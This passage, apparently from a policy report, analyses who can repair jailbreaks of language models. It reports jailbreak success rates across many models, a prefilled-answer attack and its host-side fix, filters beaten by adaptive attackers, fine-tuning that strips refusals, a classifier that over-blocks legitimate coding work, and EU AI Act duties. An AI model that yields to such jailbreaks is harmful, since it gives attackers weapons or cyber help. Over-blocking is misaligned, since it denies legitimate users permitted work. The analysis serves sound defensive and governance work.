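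Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes closed models. It puts the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical weapons requests at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports results for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, the most vulnerable model, an open-weight one from Nvidia, failed 94.3 per cent of the time, and the least vulnerable, from Google, failed 2.3 per cent of the time. That gap is large enough to matter to a deployer choosing between models. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know whether it has reasonable alignment built in, since they get no safeguards from a host.

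Providers' own disclosures are less comparable. Most major models come with a system card or model card, which describes the provider's tests. CNAS reports that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 disclosed a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, which needed hours to make it work in single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks with tools. From this, a deployer knows that a capable team can jailbreak the model, even in longer tasks with tools, but not how often the attack would succeed against its own product.

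Such statements also go out of date. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. By February, according to CNAS, the institute had developed a stronger automated method for finding jailbreaks. A deployer that read only the January report would have been overconfident within weeks.

The pharmacy can fill some of the gaps by copying MLCommons's design and making the same comparison with published techniques, using its real system prompt and a dummy version of its ordering tool. It needs a large enough sample. If a technique works on 2 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success is about 36 per cent in 50 attempts (0.98^50) and about 0.2 per cent in 300. Seeing no success in 300 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent. With the 36,500 hostile conversations a year in the earlier example,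 that would mean up to 365 successful attacks.

A provider's terms of service may also prohibit adversarial testing, which is partly why MLCommons left closed models out. A pharmacy that attacks its own assistant through a hosted model may break those terms, so it should ask for written permission before it signs up. A provider that neither warns its customers nor lets them test is in a weak position to argue later that they should have known about the failure.

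## Which party can repair the failure

Once the provider, the host and the deployer all know about a jailbreak, each can change a different part of the system. The provider can retrain the model, while a deployer such as the pharmacy can usually change only what surrounds it. These repairs differ in speed, how much of the failure pattern they stop, and how many harmless requests they block by mistake.

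### Repairs at each layer

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except where a dated case below supports them.

| Repair | Who can make it | Speed | What it stops | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Provider, or whoever fine-tuned it | Weeks to months, often the next version | Can bring a known technique close to zero in the new version | Small if done well |
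| Add or retrain a safeguard classifier | Provider or host | Days to weeks | Over 99% of one reported technique for Fable 5; less certain for new ones | Often large at first, smaller after refinement |
| Change an interface setting | Host, or a deployer with its own servers | Hours | Only attacks that need the setting | No refusals, but some software needs rewriting |
| Add a filter to the product | Deployer | Days | Many known techniques, far fewer attackers who adapt | Varies by filter |
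| Rewrite the system prompt | Deployer | Minutes to write, days to test | Some harmful answers; unreliable against jailbreaks | Usually small |
| Remove tools or restrict users | Deployer | Hours | Every action through the removed tool, but no harmful text | Customers lose the feature or access |
| Have a person approve actions | Deployer | Days to weeks | Actions that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Delay |
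| Withdraw the model | Provider, host or deployer | Hours | Everything on the withdrawn service, nothing on downloaded copies | Total |

Providers control most of the repairs that change the model's own behaviour. Zhou and colleagues sorted 50 published defences, against attacks of all kinds, by who can install them. Customers can install 20 without the provider's help. Eight of the 50 harden the model itself, and only whoever trains the model can install seven of them. The eighth trains a model for a single narrow task, so it never learns to follow general instructions and an attacker's instructions have little effect. A deployer could do that for a product that sorts emails, but not for a general assistant.

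Retraining does not have to make a model refuse many more harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports tests of plainly worded requests in seven languages. Without classifiers or a system prompt, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to about 97 per cent of harmful requests and refused only 0.03 per cent of sensitive but legitimate ones. The tests contained no jailbreaks, so they show only that a model can be trained to refuse plainly harmful requests while rarely refusing legitimate ones.

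The main drawback of retraining is that it takes time, because the provider has to recheck everything else the model does. Anthropic's reviewers found that the new model gave too much specific advice about illegal drugs. The company tightened the system prompt of its own Claude app before launch and left the training change for a later release.

A classifier is quicker to change because it is separate from the model. In Fable 5's cyber safeguards, a small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic can retrain either the detector or the second model without changing the main model. But the safeguards can act late. In a test of hacking skill, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, by which time an attacker might already have received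 some useful help.

The number of harmless requests a classifier blocks depends partly on how long the provider spends refining it. Zhou and colleagues describe an Anthropic classifier system in which attackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

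Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. For the first two months, a deployer with a health product would often have received the weaker model's answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. The update, released on 7 August, cut these diversions by about 85 per cent.

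Deployers can limit what a successful jailbreak does. Removing a tool prevents its misuse even when nobody recognises the attack, but the model can still produce harmful text. Requiring human approval lets the deployer keep the tool but takes staff time. For example, checking 1,000 proposed actions a day at one minute each takes nearly 17 hours. If a jailbreak caused two of those actions, the other 998 checks would find nothing wrong, and the reviewer may well stop looking carefully. A deployer would probably do better to require approval only for the few actions that could cause serious damage.

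### One template on 23 models

The best evidence that providers can repair a known pattern comes from a 2026 test by Barton-Cooper. Barton-Cooper ran one reusable jailbreak template on 23 models from seven providers. The template combines techniques that researchers had already described in public. Barton-Cooper put each of 179 requests for help with weapons or cyber attacks into it, and counted a success only when an AI judge gave the answer the highest possible score for specific, useful help. Most models went through the test twice, with and without the option to reason before answering. Here are some of the success rates:

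| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on every request, and three newer Claude models never failed. Models from Google and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, also improved between versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on a quarter to a third of the requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released much later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed almost every time.

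Since some companies stopped this template completely, the others can't easily argue that it exploits an unavoidable limit of the technology. They could also have found the weakness themselves, because every technique in the template was already public. Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak to the affected companies in September 2025. Some fixed it, while others later released new models that were still vulnerable.

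The test is limited evidence of repair. It used one template, and a model that resists it may fail against another. Zero successes in 179 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. Anthropic's newer models may resist the template because of general improvements rather than a fix aimed at it.

The test also cannot distinguish better training from added filters. Barton-Cooper looked for empty replies, which often mean that a filter stopped the request before the model could answer. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned nothing for about half the requests, so filters probably stopped some of the attacks. Haiku 4.5 returned no empty replies and still never failed, which suggests that its training was responsible. But a filter can also return a polite refusal, which an outsider cannot tell from a refusal by the model.

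It is also hard to separate the effects of training and filters in models from Meta and SpaceXAI. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for 114 of the 179 requests with reasoning off and for all 179 with it on, whereas Meta's older open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, failed 99.4 per cent of the time with no filter. This suggests that filters matter a great deal, but the two models also differ in training. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break when Barton-Cooper first tried the template in autumn 2025, but it failed on only 11.2 per cent of requests in the later test. SpaceXAI may have retrained it or added a new filter.

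Whether the model itself or the provider's filters stop the template matters to a customer that obtains the model without the filters, for example by downloading it. A customer that uses these models only through the provider's own service gets the combined protection of both. The provider could answer the question by running the template with its filters on and off and publishing both results.

### The Fable 5 suspension

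The repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is unusually well documented. Anthropic had expected attacks on the model, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Its automated attacker, an AI agent that could retry and break a task into smaller pieces, got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent, and Fable 5 to complete only 5 per cent. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal one.

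Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of the 9 June launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials.

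Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan write that the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models.

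The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic could not have retrained and tested a classifier in ninety minutes, so withdrawal was the only complete repair available by the deadline. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic could have paused access as soon as it heard from Amazon, but chose not to because it considered the jailbreak minor. Its later tests found that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert,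 who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask.

SecurityWeek reports a separate dispute at about the same time, in which a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. It also pointed out that its strongest safeguards run separately from the model, so getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch them off.

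Technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

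Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about 19 days, but the repair may have taken much less time, because part of that period was spent negotiating. The new classifier wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, the classifier may inconvenience far more legitimate programmers than attackers. The repair satisfied the government, but it isn't clear that it made anyone much safer.

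### Anthropic's account and CNAS's account

CNAS's analysis, published on 26 June while Fable 5 was still offline, puts more of the responsibility on the provider than Anthropic does. In CNAS's account, the Commerce Department issued its order when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". Neither of Anthropic's two posts about the episode mentions a request before the order. The press reports support CNAS's claim that there was one, though they disagree about how much time and information Anthropic received.

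Anthropic and CNAS also give different impressions of whether Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that no tester had found one. CNAS emphasises that a new automated method had made jailbreaks easier to find, citing two results from the UK AI Security Institute. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It then jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and, CNAS says, extended the jailbreak to longer tasks within days. A reader could easily conclude from this that Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak too.

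The system card confirms the first part of CNAS's account of Fable 5 but qualifies the second. After about two more days, the institute's jailbreaks sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task using tools, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They described the results as interim and warned that the time they had needed did not show how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models.

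Whether the institute's jailbreak was universal depends partly on the definition. In the system card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. CNAS requires only that the same added text draw forbidden answers across many different requests. The institute's first jailbreak worked on single questions in fields such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It might meet CNAS's definition, but it did not meet Anthropic's, because it mostly failed on long tasks. Anthropic's statement can therefore be accurate but too reassuring for deployers, particularly those whose products answer single questions.

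### What deployers could do during the suspension

Deployers could not repair Fable 5 themselves. Only a small group had the details of Amazon's technique, so deployers couldn't test whether their own products were exposed to it. They also couldn't accept the risk and keep using the model. A bank that knew the nationality of every employee lost access along with everyone else, even if it used the model only to summarise contracts. Deployers had less than five hours between the order and the shutdown, on a Friday evening.

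Deployers could change models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. A company that had tested its product on a second model could have switched over the weekend. Companies that had built everything around Fable 5 had to test a replacement in a hurry or shut down the product. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer than others, because Anthropic restored its own services first and promised the cloud platforms access "as quickly as possible".

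After the return, more harmless requests from a coding product's customers went to Opus 4.8. The deployer could report the false alarms or send coding work to another model from the start, but it could not adjust the classifier. The provider's repair changed every deployer's product, even where the jailbreak had posed little danger.

### System prompts

A deployer can change its system prompt within minutes, and Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much that helps. The company tested several models on plain requests that contained no jailbreak, both without a system prompt and with the one it uses in its Claude app.

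| Model | Harmful requests mishandled, no prompt | With the app's prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | With the app's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 1.71% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

The prompt halved the mishandled requests for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and cut them by a quarter for Sonnet 4.6. For Fable 5 it also raised wrongful refusals from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. In a product that receives mostly harmless requests, the extra wrongful refusals could outnumber the prevented harms, although a single prevented harm may matter more.

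A prompt should help less against a jailbreak, because the model receives both as text in the same sequence. Anthropic could also test its prompt on thousands of examples, which few deployers can do. So the result is better evidence that a good prompt can help than that a particular deployer's prompt will.

Deployers who buy direct access to the model also start without the app's prompt, so they miss any repairs the provider makes there. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and largely dealt with this by updating the app's prompt while it worked on the training. A counselling product built on direct access would have had the worse behaviour without the repair. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a deployer can copy the relevant parts, but only if it knows it needs them.

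### Filters that deployers buy or download

Ready-made filters work fairly well on harmful requests in plain language but much less well once a jailbreak disguises them. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, a free filter from Meta, stopped about 82 per cent of undisguised unsafe prompts but 57 per cent of jailbreak prompts. The other standard filters tested did worse, with the weakest stopping 29 per cent. The paper's own filter, designed to detect disguised requests, stopped 94 per cent of the 18,790 jailbreak prompts. But those prompts were a fixed collection, and an attacker whose prompt is blocked can reword it and try again.

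Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which attackers who tailored their methods to each defence got past all twelve defences against jailbreaks and injection, with success rates above 90 per cent for most of them. In their original tests, most of those defences had attack success rates near zero. Another study broke all eight injection defences it examined, with success rates above 50 per cent for each. In *Red-TTT* (2026), putting a ready-made filter in front of an open-weight model lowered an adaptive attacker's success rate only from 77.5 per cent to between 59 and 63 per cent.

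Many published claims about filters leave out how the filter performs against adaptive attackers, who know it is there and can keep trying. Of the 20 defences in Zhou and colleagues' review that protect a model's behaviour, only five had a full test against such attackers, and eight had none. A deployer choosing a filter should therefore ask the seller how it performed against them.

How much a filter helps also depends on the model behind it. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models on 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from automated attackers that revised their attempts. A filter that catches fixed disguises would add little to either model, since it would mostly stop attacks that already fail. The same filter could make a large difference for an open-weight model with no other protection.

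When attacks are rare, a filter can block far more harmless conversations than attacks. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless conversations and stops 57 per cent of otherwise successful jailbreaks. With the pharmacy's traffic in the earlier example, it would block about 500 harmless conversations a day to prevent roughly one successful attack. That might be acceptable if blocked customers could reach a person instead, but not if they lost the service. A deployer can measure this before launch by running the filter on old conversations and counting how many it would have blocked.

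A deployer has one advantage over the provider in building a filter, because it knows what the product is for. A provider's classifier must let chemists discuss chemistry, but a travel company's assistant can refuse every question that isn't about travel. That rule inconveniences few real customers and narrows what an attacker can ask for. An attacker can still disguise a forbidden request as a travel question, so the rule makes jailbreaks harder without preventing them.

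Limits on tools can work without detecting the attack. Zhou and colleagues describe defences that deployers can add themselves, such as software that checks every proposed tool call against a fixed set of permissions. Researchers designed these defences mainly against prompt injection, but a permission check works the same way against a jailbreak because it depends only on the proposed action. Fixed permissions also block useful actions that nobody foresaw. For products that act on the world, tool limits are probably a better first defence to add than a filter.

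### Open-weight copies that no fix reaches

A provider can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, but when it repairs an open-weight model, it publishes a new version and the old copies stay as they were. Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed far less often than K2.5 in Barton-Cooper's test, but anyone who has K2.5 can keep running it. The provider can't recall those copies or put a classifier in front of them, so its best chance to repair a known pattern is before release.

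A deployer with its own copy of a model can do some of what a provider would do for a hosted one. It can download the newer version, add a filter or, if it has the skill, fine-tune the model to refuse the pattern. Sometimes changing a setting helps. Switching on reasoning cut Kimi K2.5's failures from 99.4 per cent to 23.5 per cent, a larger reduction than any purchased filter achieved in the tests above, but it also made answers slower and more expensive. The same setting barely helped DeepSeek V4 Pro and made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, slightly worse, so a deployer has to test it on the model it uses.

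A deployer's repair protects its own customers and systems, but it doesn't stop an attacker who downloads the model. Someone who wants weapon instructions from K2.5 can run it at home without going through a deployer. The provider can't repair those copies later. If a provider releases a model that fails against techniques already in public reports, the deployer can reasonably say that the provider passed up the only repair that would have reached everyone.

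Many deployers use open-weight models through a host, which can add its own classifiers. A deployer should check that the host runs the repaired model. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published version. Customers can run this kind of test on open-weight models by comparing samples of the host's answers with samples from the original. The comparison can show that the model has changed, but customers need a separate jailbreak test to find out whether the change made it more vulnerable.

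### Deployers that stay on an old version

Providers often sell several versions of a hosted model at once, and older versions may have weaknesses that newer ones lack. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded on three quarters of the hacking tasks against Opus 4.7 and one twentieth against Fable 5. Part of that gap exists because Anthropic deliberately blocks more security work on Fable 5 and directs legitimate security professionals to Opus 4.8. Still, a deployer that moves from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 gets much stronger protection.

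Deployers have good reasons to stay on an old model version. They have tested their product on it, written prompts for it and perhaps won a regulator's approval for it. A new version can also be worse in some respects. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A deployer that upgrades to escape one weakness therefore has to test for others.

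The provider has two ways to help customers who stay on an old version. It can put an improved classifier in front of that version, as SpaceXAI may have done with Grok 4, or it can retire the version and force everyone to move, as Anthropic eventually did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Retiring a hosted model ends all use of it, but a short deadline leaves customers little time to test the replacement.

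Responsibility should depend on the options each side had. If the provider warned its customers, offered a repaired version and gave them a reasonable time to switch, a deployer that stayed on the old version has chosen to keep the weakness. That choice may still be justified if, say, the old model only sorts internal documents. If the provider kept selling the old version without a warning, or could have added a classifier it already used elsewhere, it has failed to make a repair that only it could make.

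### An interface option that a host can switch off

Some weaknesses depend on how the host accepts requests. Certain interfaces let the calling software write the beginning of the model's answer. Developers have used this to control format, for example to make the answer start as structured data. But safety training in many models mostly affects the opening words of an answer, so an attacker who writes those words can get around it.

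In April 2026 Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, published results from 420 attempts on each of ten models, reached through several hosts. Seven models accepted a pre-written opening, and between 0.5 and 15.7 per cent of the attempts on each succeeded. The interface rejected the opening for the other three, and no attempt on them succeeded. These rates overstate how often the models gave dangerous help, because they include cases where a model only revealed its system prompt.

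Whether a model is exposed can depend on its host. OpenAI's own interface rejects pre-written openings, but Do could use them with GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure. Amazon's Bedrock rejected them for the models tested, and Google's cloud platform accepted them for Gemini but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the option from its Claude 4.6 models altogether.

Switching the option off stops this attack completely and doesn't make the model refuse harmless questions. Developers who relied on the option have to rewrite some software, and Anthropic suggests other ways to control the format. The underlying weakness stays in the model, so the provider still has a reason to retrain it. But the host can switch the option off within hours. A host that knows about the problem and leaves the option on by default has little excuse.

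A person typing into a chat window normally can't pre-write the opening of the model's answer, because the deployer's software builds the request. The deployer should make sure that this software doesn't pass on pre-written openings from outside. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is also the host, and Do found that three popular programs for hosting models accept pre-written openings unless an administrator adds a check. Moving a product to another host can also reopen the weakness, even if the model stays the same, so the deployer should repeat the test after every move.

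## European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually a "provider". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots), or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes.

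The Act therefore distinguishes the company that trained the model (the model provider) from the company that built the product around it (the system provider).

| How the pharmacy gets its assistant | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds it on a hosted model | The model's maker | The pharmacy | The pharmacy |
| Builds it on an open-weight model | The model's maker | The pharmacy | The pharmacy |
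| Buys a finished assistant from a software firm | The model's maker | The software firm | The pharmacy |
| Uses the model maker's own chat app | The model's maker | The model's maker | The pharmacy |

A pharmacy that builds its own assistant has the duties of both a system provider and a deployer. Its customers have none of these duties because their use is private.

Most duties of system providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body has to check. An assistant that only takes orders is probably not high-risk, but one that tells patients whether two medicines are safe together might be, if it counts as a medical device. For an ordinary chat product with a known jailbreak, most of the Act's relevant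 duties therefore fall on the model provider.

### What the model provider must document and test

The European Commission's *Article 53*, from its online edition of the Act, requires model providers to write and update documentation for companies that want to build on the model. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's list of what it should contain includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, input and output formats, and information about the training data, but not known jailbreaks or their success rates. A system provider could argue that a jailbreak that works on 2 per cent of attempts is a limitation it needs to understand, but the model provider could answer that the details are confidential, since the duty doesn't override trade secrets.

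Article 53 of the AI Act requires model makers to give documentation to companies that build AI systems with their models. A pharmacy that buys a finished assistant has no right to it. Makers of models released under a free and open-source licence don't have to write it unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the wording of the extra duties for these models, which include documented adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Providers must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. These duties also cover open-weight models.

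A jailbreak that yields help with chemical weapons fits this scheme well, because the provider has to look for that danger and reduce it. A jailbreak that makes one pharmacy's assistant send out painkillers probably doesn't, because systemic risks are those with a significant impact across the EU market. The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which are those that have led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. A researcher's report of a jailbreak that has caused none of these wouldn't count, however dangerous the technique.

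These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Teichmann puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act's most direct rule on manipulated input is in Article 15. High-risk systems must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" and, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

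A jailbreak seems to fall within the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities, though a defendant could raise doubts. A customer who jailbreaks a public assistant has permission to use it, so it's arguable whether that customer is an unauthorised third party. The Act also requires only an "appropriate" level of resilience, which nobody has quantified. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk.

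The bigger difficulty is that this duty falls on the system provider, which usually can't retrain the model. It can limit the model's tools, require human approval or add filters. These measures may be enough for many products, but they may not be for one whose main output is text, such as medical advice. In Teichmann's account of the work under Article 15, the model provider trains a robust model and discloses its known limits, the system provider validates it for the application, and the deployer monitors it. That is a sensible way to organise the work, but Article 15 sets requirements only for high-risk systems, so the system provider has to get the model provider's help in some other way.

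Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Once a jailbreak is public, a system provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee someone trying it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must promptly tell the provider and the national authority and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

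The duty to stop could matter a great deal for known jailbreaks because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk tool to rank emergency patients and reads a public report that a jailbreak works on the underlying model. If patients could plausibly use the jailbreak to change their ranking, the hospital may have to switch the tool off. Article 26 has no explicit exception for a hospital whose patients would be worse off without the tool, so the hospital would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and doesn't trigger the duty.

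None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

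The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a tool in 2027 and use it for years without being subject to the duties in Article 26, even if the tool had a known jailbreak. Replacing the model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, which gives its maker a small reason not to upgrade.

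### A rule on circumventing safeguards

The Digital Omnibus also added a ban concerning non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026 to any AI system, high-risk or not. A provider may not put a system on the market if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

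According to the amendment's preamble, this misuse includes circumventing the safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as possible measures, and calls measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A known jailbreak that reliably produces such images comes close to meeting the definition of a reproducible outcome. A provider that receives a report of one must take reasonable corrective action. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, since it can't correct open-source copies in the same way.

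A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material. A design studio that uses an image generator with poor safeguards to make lawful advertisements commits no breach, even though the generator's provider does. This closely follows the usual division of responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider here is the provider of the system, so a small company that builds an image app on someone else's model also has to correct the circumvention, with whatever means it has. Teichmann puts the maximum fine for prohibited practices at 7 per cent of global turnover or €35 million.

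### When a downstream company takes over as provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if an employer uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer takes on all of a provider's duties for that system, and the original provider is no longer its provider.

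The original provider still has to help. Before the Digital Omnibus, Article 25 already required it to provide the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The amended version specifies that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. The amendment also lets authorities fine companies that don't comply.

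This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to warn a business customer about a known jailbreak. The employer could ask which attack techniques work on the assistant and how often, and for access to test its own configuration, which many providers' terms otherwise prohibit. But the wording leaves unclear how much detail the provider must give, and whether it must report failures it discovers after the handover. The provision also doesn't apply to the pharmacy's order assistant, which isn't high-risk.

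A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable in some respects, since a company that sells an assistant for office work shouldn't have to support every customer who decides to rank patients with it, and a customer who ignores a clear restriction is acting against advice. But one sentence in the terms of use is enough to remove the duty, and providers have an obvious reason to include it. The provider then has no duty to help customers who ignore the restriction, even though they most need to know how the assistant fails.

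Article 25 separately requires a company that supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. There is no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open-source licence. A company that builds a high-risk product directly on a bare model will probably have to rely on this rule, because the duty to disclose failure modes is written for the original provider of a system. The AI Office may recommend standard contract terms, which could specifically require jailbreak test results.

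The Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the duty to disclose failure modes begins in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Companies that modify a model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so it matters whether a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects this to happen if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

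The threshold requires far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Computing power in training grows roughly with the amount of text processed, so if the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to train it on about another 5 trillion to cross the threshold. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that fine-tuning on about a thousand examples can remove most refusals. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 1 million tokens, or one five-millionth of the threshold.

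The test measures how much a company trained a model, which is a poor guide to whether the company made the model less safe. The Commission wanted to let companies adapt models without heavy paperwork, and the test may be fair for documentation duties. But it gives nearly the opposite result from comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one when used to decide who should be responsible for a new weakness.

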